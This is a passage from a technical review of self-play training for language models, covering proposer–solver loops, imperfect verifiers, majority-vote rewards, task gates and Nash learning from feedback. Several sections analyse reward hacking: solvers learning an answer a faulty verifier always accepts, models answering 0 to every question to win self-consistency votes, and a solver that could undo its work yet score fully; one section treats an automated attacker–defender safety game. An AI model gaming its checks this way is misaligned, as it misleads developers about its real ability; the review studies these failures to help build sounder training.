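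The jumps, however, may come from the estimation method. For tasks of finding a program, every value is close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, and the values in the other columns also fall into two groups. The method trains the model for several passes through the data and reports the estimate from the pass with the shortest total description. A slight change in the data could change which pass is chosen and multiply the estimate. Within each group, the program-finding values rose by no more than about 3 per cent over the run, which looks more like a plateau than a violent fluctuation.

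The proposer's rewards suggest a more concrete reason for stalling, which is that many of its proposals fail. Liu and colleagues write that rewards increased for all three kinds of task, but their figures show the proposer's reward for "find the input" tasks falling from −0.15 to −0.46. Under Absolute Zero's scoring, only failed proposals earn less than zero, and none earns less than −1, so at least 46 per cent of the proposals in the last iteration must have failed. The solver, with a reward of 0.94, got at least 96 per cent of its tasks right.

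By the end, the proposer was producing many unusable tasks, and the solver found almost all the usable ones easy. This can happen even if Python runs all the code correctly. Absolute Zero fills gaps in a batch with tasks from earlier rounds, so much of the solver's practice was probably on old problems.

Liu and colleagues describe these experiments as small and diagnostic. They note that epiplexity is new and not widely validated, and that a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the tasks people care about. They recommend enlarging the model as training proceeds and having it look for outside information when it stops improving, but the experiments don't test either remedy.

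### What outside input changes

SPICE and R-Few bring in material that the model didn't write. SPICE's proposer reads a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer it without seeing the document. R-Few shows the proposer a few human-written examples. The table gives averages over the same nine tests. General-Reasoner is a comparison model trained on the whole human-labelled dataset that R-Few takes its examples from.

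| Training | Outside input | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both kinds of input raised scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points over R-Zero. Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gaps.

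It is also unclear what made the outside material useful. SPICE's documents supply both new subjects and correct answers, and R-Zero lacks the correct answers. An experiment could separate the two by letting the proposer read documents while still rewarding the solver for its most common answer. R-Few also changes several things at once, since its solver trains on the human examples and skips questions whose solve rate is below 30 or above 70 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a delayed plateau.

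A loop can also stall because its tasks are too hard. In long tasks, such as arranging something across several apps, a solver may fail every attempt and so learn nothing from comparing them. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all get the same score is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts and a 5 per cent chance of success, this is 66 per cent.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by rewarding partial progress. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, announces a task and then carries it out, saving a snapshot after each subtask. This ensures that the task is possible. A solver that fails still earns a reward equal to the share of snapshots it reproduced. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that eight of them all get the same score falls from certainty to 3 × (1/3)⁸,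 or about 1 in 2,200.

*Explorer-Zero* used self-play to train a 30-billion-parameter model that completed 59.67 per cent of the test tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The best competing self-play method scored 7.74 points lower. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.65 per cent, only about three points higher than *Explorer-Zero*, which used no such tasks. That is a substantial result, because people had spent five months building AppWorld's data.

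But the subtask score counts any state the solver passed through, so a solver that reaches every snapshot and then undoes its work gets full marks. The method also still depends on an environment that people built. That environment gives the proposer real consequences to discover, which a model writing questions from memory doesn't have.

### Starting without a pretrained model

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes the human text too. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner practises predicting the output one byte at a time. Any string the generator writes is a valid program in this language.

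They first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes. Instead, they compare the direction in which a program's output would move the learner's weights with the direction in which the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is high when the two directions are similar. Output that the learner can already predict causes almost no change, and random output should push the weights in unrelated directions. CompassPlay makes a similar comparison but needs reference problems for it.

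They tested the learner on text, images, sound, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. The error fell as computing power C increased, following the curve

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is the level at which the error would stop falling. Drawing programs at random from the same language worked much less well. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence, whereas the trained generator had written both by round 512.

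This loop also showed the steady rise in epiplexity that Liu and colleagues didn't find in Absolute Zero. The researchers built datasets from increasingly long stretches of the generator's training and trained a new million-parameter network on each. Data from later in training contained more learnable structure and led to better predictions on real text, images and sound. This is good evidence that a closed loop can keep producing useful data for a while. But a network with random weights still has nearly everything to learn, so the result may not apply to a model already trained on most of the internet.

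Even here, "zero data" needs some qualification, because the researchers used error on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to update the weights. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and a baseline trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code. The fitted curve for text has an exponent of 0.123, so halving the part of the error above E takes about 280 times as much computing power.

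The error can't fall below E because predicting text partly depends on knowing facts, such as the capital of France, that running programs can't reveal. Cowsik and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to isolate general patterns and perhaps speed up ordinary training, not as a replacement for human data. When they used the finished network as the starting point for training on images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million, not counting the self-play itself.

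### Why Go runs out of problems more slowly

Cowsik and colleagues point out that Go is closed in the same way. AlphaZero's entire training follows from a short program, and a computer with unlimited time could solve the game by brute force. So the lack of outside data can't by itself explain why language-model loops stall so much sooner.

One difference is that when a Go program improves through self-play, its opponent improves by the same amount, and the opponent's better moves create harder positions. The program only has to try to win, not invent interesting problems. It can't fill the game with trivial positions, as a proposer can fill a batch with trivial programs, because a player that makes things easy for its opponent loses. The rules also give every finished game a correct result, however strong the players become.

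The other difference is that playing Go is both the training task and the goal. A proposer–solver loop can keep producing suitably difficult tasks that have little to do with the tests its developers care about.

Even in Go, playing a stronger opponent doesn't expose a player to every problem worth solving. To teach KataGo about large rings of stones, its developer had to bring in examples from outside self-play, as R-Few does.

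## What does an imperfect verifier do to the guarantees?

Self-play finds an equilibrium of the game as the verifier scores it, so a strategy that is unbeatable under a faulty verifier may be poor in the game the developers intended. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is an extreme case. Errors do limited damage if they are small for every pair of strategies the players could use, but few verifiers are guaranteed to meet this condition.

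### The cost of a small error

Let û(x, y) be the payoff that the verifier gives player 1 when the players use strategies x and y, and let u(x, y) be the payoff that a perfect verifier would give. Player 2 gets the negative in each case. If û and u never differ by more than d, then

max over x′ of u(x′, y) ≤ max over x′ of û(x′, y) + d

min over y′ of u(x, y′) ≥ min over y′ of û(x, y′) − d.

In each game, the combined exploitability of x and y is the maximum minus the minimum. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore shows that if their combined exploitability is e in the scored game, it is at most e + 2d in the true game. For example, if e is 0.02 and d is 0.01, their combined exploitability in the true game is at most 0.04.

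*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves a similar result for games that need not be zero-sum. Suppose no payoff differs by more than ε between two games. If no player can gain more than γ by deviating in one game, then with the same strategies no player can gain more than γ + 2ε by deviating in the other. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that the payoffs can be less accurate where a player is doing badly in the scored game.

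The bound depends on d, the verifier's largest error on any answer. Suppose player 1's payoff runs from 0 to 1, and the verifier always accepts one particular worthless answer. Then d is 1, even if the verifier is right about every other answer, and the bound is uninformative because the combined exploitability cannot exceed 1 anyway. Developers usually rate a verifier by its average error on a sample of answers, but training rewards the players for finding its worst error.

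### How a rare fault takes over

Suppose a solver's honest answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and the verifier judges them all correctly. The solver also occasionally writes a kind of answer that is always wrong but that the verifier always accepts. At first, it writes an average of one such answer for every 10,000 honest ones. Someone who read 1,000 answers would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only honest ones.

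Exponential weights, another name for multiplicative weights, multiplies the odds between two kinds of answer by exp(η × the difference in their average rewards) at each update, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 per update. The odds become even after

ln(10,000) / 0.04 ≈ 230 updates.

| Updates | Faulty answers | Answers accepted | Answers that are right |
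|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 23% | 69% | 46% |
| 230 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 300 | 94% | 98% | 3% |

For the first 100 updates, almost nothing seems to happen. After that, the reward climbs faster and faster while the solver gets worse.

The solver learns to exploit a fault more slowly when its honest answers succeed more often. If 90 per cent of honest answers succeed, the odds of exploiting the fault would take 921 updates to become even, compared with 184 if 50 per cent succeed. A proposer that keeps the solve rate near one half therefore preserves the advantage of exploiting any fault the solver can find.

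The example simplifies real training because exponential weights updates every kind of answer each time, while a language model learns only from the answers it writes. With 1,000 answers per update, the faulty kind would at first appear about once in ten updates. A fault does no harm if the model never writes an answer that triggers it.

### Random errors and learnable ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a milder case, in which the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. They treat training with GRPO as a form of natural selection, where kinds of answer that earn more than average become more common. The outcome then depends on

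J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

Wrong answers die out when J is positive, though the verifier's errors slow the process, and take over when J is negative. In an experiment that added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, the change from improvement to decline came at J = 0, as predicted.

In the worked example, J starts at almost 1, but the solver still ends up giving wrong answers. This happens because the verifier wrongly accepts only one kind of answer, and the solver can learn to produce that kind.

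Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final accuracy when training time is limited. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first. Gupta and Joshi also warn that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, while the answers keep changing during training.

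Developers can correct for a verifier's known error rates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust training for the rates at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The correction improved reasoning under both artificial and real verifier errors. But a correction that uses one rate for all wrong answers can't cancel the advantage of a particular wrong answer that always passes.

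### What each kind of verifier can get wrong

Verifiers differ in which errors they make, and so in what a player can exploit.

| Verifier | What it establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Who won under the rules as written | The written rules may not match the intended game |
| Running a program | What the program returned, or which tests it passed | The output may vary between runs, and tests may miss bugs |
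| Comparison with an answer key | Whether the answer matches the key | The key may be wrong, or a right answer may have an unexpected form |
| Proof checker | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | The statement may be trivial, or may not mean what its author intended |
| Majority vote | Which answer the model gives most often | The most common answer may be wrong |
| Learned judge | Which answer the judge scores highest | Style or empty phrases may earn a high score |

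Game rules come closest to what the theorems assume, because they make no errors when applied correctly. Problems can still arise if the rules being scored differ from the intended game. For example, the scoring script for Adversarial Taboo allowed nonsense.

Program tests tend to pass some programs they should reject, because they check only part of a program's behaviour. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied this in training runs where the tests had natural gaps rather than artificial errors. Undeserved passes did not become more common, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts when J is positive. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. That reward was concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance, a pattern that an average over all the tasks would have hidden.

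Answer checkers tend to fail in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, one audit found that common set-ups of maths checkers accepted from 54 to 95 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. A false rejection wastes a good attempt, but it doesn't train the solver to repeat a worthless answer.

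A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest of these verifiers on correctness because it accepts only valid proofs, but it doesn't check whether a statement was worth proving. In an ordinary maths exercise, the danger is that someone has translated the exercise wrongly into formal language. A proposer–solver loop may have no original exercise, so a valid proof can still be useless, as with the padded statements that Bailey and colleagues' proposer learned to write.

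Learned judges make it possible to train on essays, advice and other tasks without a definite answer. They are also the easiest verifiers to exploit, and using several of them helps less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges make such similar errors that together they are worth about two independent votes.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A majority vote, as in R-Zero, needs neither an answer key nor a judge. Each attempt at a question earns a reward for matching the most common answer or, in some versions, a reward based on the share of attempts that gave the same answer.

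This is a coordination game, the opposite of a zero-sum game, because all the attempts gain when they agree. Any unanimous answer is a Nash equilibrium, since an attempt that differed from the rest would get less reward. A question with one right answer therefore has as many of these equilibria as it has possible answers, and the reward does not favour the right one.

The equilibrium that training approaches depends on the solver's starting point. Suppose a solver gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If the reward for an answer is the share of sampled answers that match it, the wrong answer earns about 0.40 and the right one about 0.35. Training then strengthens the wrong answer more, which widens its lead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability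 of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The same process helps when the right answer is the most likely one at the start, since it can raise the chance of success from 40 per cent to near certainty. That could explain why such training often improves scores at first.

Developers can reward variety to try to stop a model from collapsing onto a single answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies how strong that incentive has to be. GRPO divides each reward by how much the rewards in the group vary. A fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if developers add it before this division, but not if they add it afterwards. This is plausibly because rewards vary little in a nearly unanimous group, so the division magnifies the reward for agreeing but not a bonus added later. Even when the bonus prevents collapse, it only keeps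 the answers varied and doesn't identify the right one.

In experiments, models have learned to give the same final answer to almost any question, which is a stranger failure than converging on the first majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that held-out test accuracy collapsed at about the time the model's self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text before giving its repeated answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two attempts at science questions by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates. The model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Each attempt received the full reward because all the attempts agreed.

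The theorem about a single question doesn't predict this, since 0 was presumably not the most common answer to every question at the start. But one network answers all the questions, so it can win every vote by always giving the same answer, without solving any of them.

Milder versions are harder to notice. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, agreement rose much faster with voted labels than with true ones, without a matching rise in accuracy.

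A wrong vote isn't always harmful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across whole batches of questions have a common component. If wrong votes push the network in unrelated directions, they may largely cancel, leaving an update close to the one that true labels would give. If the answer is always 0, every error pushes the network in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. The paper describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

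*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that detects when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey concludes that such safeguards help, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Controlling the tasks instead of the reward

In a proposer–solver loop, the proposer also affects which answers the solver settles on, because it chooses the questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether how the loop scores answers matters more than which tasks it lets into training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver for up to 700 updates.

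In the main task, taken from Absolute Zero, the solver predicts the output of a Python program. A second task uses a small language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, if x is 2 and y is −5, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5. The model has not seen this language before, and every expression that runs gives a single integer.

The solver is trained with one of two rewards. The grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the computer's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward is the share of 16 attempts that give the same answer, so if 12 attempts agree, each of the 12 earns 0.75, even if their answer is wrong. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts counted as solved. An attempt counts as solved if it matches the computer's output in the grounded version, or the proposer's own claimed output in the self-consistency version.

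A task may also have to pass a gate before it enters training. For Python, the gate works like Absolute Zero's check that a program runs and gives the same output twice, so it would reject a program that prints a set of words in a different order each run. For the small language, the gate checks that the expression gives a result on a grid of 25 inputs. With the gate off, the loop admits anything in a readable format.

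The table shows accuracy for the seven combinations Pu and colleagues ran. They did not run the eighth, a self-checked proposer and a grounded solver with the gate on.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Self-checked | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
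| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Self-checked | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-checked | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well with the gate as one rewarded for correct answers, even though the gate never reveals the correct answer. Without the gate, every version's performance fell to almost zero.

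The self-consistent solvers failed because they learned to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 updates, their reward was close to 1 while their accuracy was close to 0. The grounded solvers failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Python ran these programs correctly, but the solver could no longer learn to predict the results.

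On the small language, only the self-consistent solvers collapsed. The grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, because no expression in that language has an ambiguous output. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that no reward is sufficient without the gate. Pu and colleagues explain that the language itself serves the same function as the gate here. The test had only 150 problems, so the gap between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is three problems.

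### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fraction of the programs it should have rejected (the leak rate). They tested this on Python, with the self-checked proposer and the self-consistent solver. A leak rate of 5 per cent raised the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but 0.004 at 40 per cent.

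A broader average over several kinds of test fell below its starting level of 0.313 only at a much higher leak rate, 70 per cent. At 40 per cent it was still 0.329. With a strict gate, however, it reached 0.619, so at 40 per cent the loop had already lost nearly all the benefit of training.

Pu and colleagues contrast this with the theory of Rad and colleagues. If J measures the gate, a leak rate of 40 per cent gives J = 0.6, well inside the region where learning should succeed. They argue that a loop is more fragile because bad tasks influence which tasks the proposer writes next. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues' J describes a verifier that scores answers, whereas here the gate leaked and the reward did not depend on the truth at all.

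Another experiment suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 updates and then introduced a 5 per cent leak. At update 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. But the same leak had lowered accuracy by less than one point when it was present from the start. Only repeated runs could show whether the timing of the leak matters.

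Surprisingly, on Python with the gate off, the self-consistent solver collapsed sooner when the proposer was grounded, meaning that it knew the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver agrees with itself most easily. Elsewhere they write that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. On the small language, however, the solver with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (0.38 against 0.18), so the effect may be specific to Python.

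The study shows that the choice of tasks, as well as the reward, can tie a loop to the truth. It doesn't show that a gate makes self-consistency safe in general, because it covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters. The science questions on which Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 also had definite answers, and that model had trained for 846 updates, longer than any run by Pu and colleagues. Even with the strict gate, the loop plateaued, as loops with a sound verifier often do.

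### A safety theorem scored by a reward model

When answers have no definite output that could be repeated, a learned judge usually decides the game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze such a game. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange, giving −1 to an unsafe reply and at least 0 to a safe one. The defender tries to maximize the score and the attacker tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. They prove that in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

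To prove this, suppose that in equilibrium some prompt drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the defender's equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every request, so it would gain by switching, which is impossible in equilibrium.

This follows from the zero-sum structure, and it covers prompts that never came up in training. But it assumes the players have reached an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will get them there, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gave a score of at least 0. If the reward model mistakes some harmful replies for safe ones, a defender in equilibrium may produce them. The attacker has no incentive to expose this mistake, because it gets no reward for a harmful reply that the reward model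 approves.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but a language model normally samples its replies at random. For a random defender, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. This doesn't rule out a defender that replies unsafely to some prompt half the time, if its other replies to that prompt score 1.

Unlike the game in the theorem, the game used in training also rewards correct formatting and attacks that keep the intent of the original prompt. According to the appendix, these rewards can be treated as constraints on which strategies the players may use, so the theorem applies unchanged. However, the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the appendix's example constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests. A repaired proof would have to assume that some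 permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

In practice, self-play made all five tested models safer on most measures, and generally safer than training against a fixed set of attacks did. The models also improved when scored by judges not used in training, so the gains can't all come from exploiting the reward model. The models still gave some unsafe replies, and some of the models became less helpful.

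### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge also limits how far the loop can improve the solver. Once the solver's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart, the judge's scores can no longer guide improvement. Training the judge could raise this limit, but a judge that learns from its own scores may just become more confident in its mistakes.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) uses a proposer, a solver and a judge, which scores both questions and answers without ground truth. The paper describes rewarding the judge for writing scores in a format that a program can read. This reward keeps the loop running but doesn't depend on whether the scores are accurate.

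*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge on pairs of answers in which one counts as better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer in a single attempt.

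If J(y) is the judge's score for an answer, training reduces the average of

−log σ(J(better) − J(worse)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This widens the gap between the two scores in the direction set by the label. The judge's own opinion never determines the label.

The labels can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues checked them with Claude Opus 4.8, a language model outside the training loop. It agreed with 87.9 per cent of the solver–proposer labels at first, but agreement fell to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder. For the combined answers, it agreed with only 21.1 per cent of the labels in the first iteration. Agreement stayed below half until the fourth iteration, then rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. Since the judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of label, only about 55 per cent of its first labels were right by this measure,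 slightly better than chance.

Despite this start, training the judge helped. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. Other language models graded the answers to the open-ended tasks, which are mostly writing and general requests.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
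| J-Zero with solver–proposer pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero with combined-answer pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero with both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed judge, the method still achieved most of the gain, 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. The trained judge mattered more in later iterations, since the fixed-judge version levelled off after about three while the full version kept improving through all ten. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the full method gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

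The judge's own accuracy also rose, from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent, on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. The gain was largest, at 4.8 points, on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which is good evidence that the judge did not merely learn to favour polished answers.

The judge's accuracy depends partly on its starting point, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that its developers had trained on curated preference data. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the loop. The judge's accuracy also depends on two assumptions that no step in the training checks: that practice makes the solver better than the proposer, and that splitting a task produces a better answer.

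The assumption about practice could fail if the solver learned a fault that the judge rewarded. Training would still count the solver's faulty answers as better than the proposer's, so the judge would learn to prefer the fault even more. Chu and colleagues saw no such collapse, but they ran only ten iterations, or 150 solver updates. In the worked example, faulty answers would still make up only about 4 per cent of all answers at that point.

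## Which weaker guarantees can be had for language models?

Some convergence results cover games that language models play, but their conclusions are weaker or their assumptions stronger than those of the theorem for finite zero-sum games. The result closest to that theorem applies when a judge compares two answers instead of scoring one. If each player tries to write the answer the judge prefers, one player's gain is always the other's loss.

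### A game between two answers

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices, and the language model learns to write high-scoring answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y.

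In the resulting game, one player writes y and earns P(y ≻ y′), while the other writes y′ and earns 1 − P(y ≻ y′). The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. With a length limit it is also finite, and its value is ½ because both players are in the same position. If a judge's verdict depends on which answer comes first, averaging the verdicts for the two orders makes the game constant-sum again.

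An equilibrium therefore exists even when there is no best answer. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people. Group 1 prefers B to A, group 2 prefers A to C, and group 3 prefers C to B. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs. Between A and B, all of group 1 and half of everyone else choose B, which is two thirds of all people. The table gives the probability that a random person prefers the row's answer to the column's.

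| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If a model always gives the same answer, an opponent can win two thirds of the comparisons. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of the comparisons against every opponent, so this mixture is the equilibrium. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because B would have to score higher than A, A higher than C, and C higher than B.

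Small differences in group size can change which answer a score-maximising model gives, but they barely change the equilibrium. Suppose group 1 makes up 32 per cent of people and the others 34 per cent each. The best-fitting scores then put A slightly ahead, so a model that maximises its score always answers A, although 66 per cent of people prefer B to A. The equilibrium gives A and B 34 per cent of the time each and C 32 per cent. If group 1 were slightly larger than the others, the score-maximising model would always answer B.

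Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. That is reasonable for the population as a whole, but each person still gets a random answer rather than the one their group likes.

### One learner is enough

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) studies the same equilibrium under the name "minimax winner", a term from voting theory. The paper proves that a single learner can find this equilibrium by playing against itself. Two identical learners that start from the same strategy would face the same payoffs in every round and make the same updates, so the second is redundant.

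If the learner's regret after T rounds is R, the earlier equation for zero-sum games gives a combined exploitability of 2R/T for its average strategy played against itself. This goes to zero as T increases if R grows more slowly than T.

In training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares every pair (28 comparisons for eight answers), and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If people's preferences do follow a hidden score, the minimax winner is the policy with the highest score, so the method loses nothing in that case.

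The proof assumes that the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also in the set. This assumption may not hold for a network of fixed size. The proof covers the average policy rather than the last one, and it doesn't show that training a neural network achieves low regret. Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

### A guarantee for the last policy

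Munos and colleagues prove a result about the last policy instead. They change player 1's payoff to

P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ),

where π and π′ are the two players' policies, μ is a reference policy such as the starting model, KL measures how far a policy has moved from μ, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The game is still constant-sum, and it has exactly one equilibrium, π*.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. With suitable step sizes, the policy after T rounds satisfies

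KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. With τ = 0.01, it takes about 8 million.

A small penalty slows convergence, but a large one moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game. Since no opponent can gain by deviating in the penalised game, rearranging the payoffs gives

P(π′ ≻ π*) ≤ ½ + τ·KL(π′, μ).

If an opponent always gives the same answer, and the reference policy assigns that answer probability q, the opponent's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q). With τ = 0.01 and q equal to one in a million, the opponent wins at most 64 per cent of comparisons. But the probability of a particular text of several hundred words may be below 10^−100, and the bound on the win rate is then above 1, which is too high to give any guarantee.

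The convergence proof also assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every possible answer. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, where changing one answer's probability also affects others.

Both convergence results concern the preference model used in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Munos and colleagues assume a known preference model. If that model never differs much from people's real preferences, the error bound for verifiers limits the effect of the difference. If the model favours longer answers, the equilibrium may consist of padded answers.

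Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise texts, using a neural version of Nash-MD that the proof doesn't cover. The language model PaLM 2 Large compared the summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Training | Against the starting model | Against the RLHF model | Against the self-play model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0 | – | 51.1 |
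| Self-play | 98.3 | 48.9 | – |
| Nash-MD, blend with 1/8 weight on the starting model | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Nash-MD, blend with 3/4 weight on the starting model | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Against the starting model only | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The version with a weight of one eighth beat all 13 other models in the full comparison. This is encouraging, but none of the others had been trained to beat it, so its exploitability is unknown. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods and weren't trying to show that one was better.

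The last row gives reason to doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in practice. A model that trained only against the starting model should have done best against that opponent, but it did worst. Either training did not reach a best response, or PaLM 2 judged differently from the preference model used in training.

### What low regret guarantees in other games

Many games that language models play are not constant-sum. Low regret still leads to a kind of equilibrium in these games, but a much weaker one.

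If both players' average regret goes to zero, their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, whatever the payoffs are. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain on average by committing to a fixed strategy before a mediator draws a pair and tells each player which strategy to use. The record of play defines such a distribution if the mediator picks one of the T recorded rounds at random and tells each player to repeat the strategy they used in it. By the definition of regret, a player who committed to one fixed strategy instead would gain at most R/T on average, where R is that player's total regret over the T rounds, so the possible gain shrinks to zero as average regret does.

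One weakness is that the players may depend on the mediator. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a game in which two players each choose a or b, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that during training both play a in odd rounds and b in even rounds, so they always match. If each then plays its average strategy independently, they match only half the time. If one training run settles on a and another on b, players from the two runs never match, although each always matched its own training partner.

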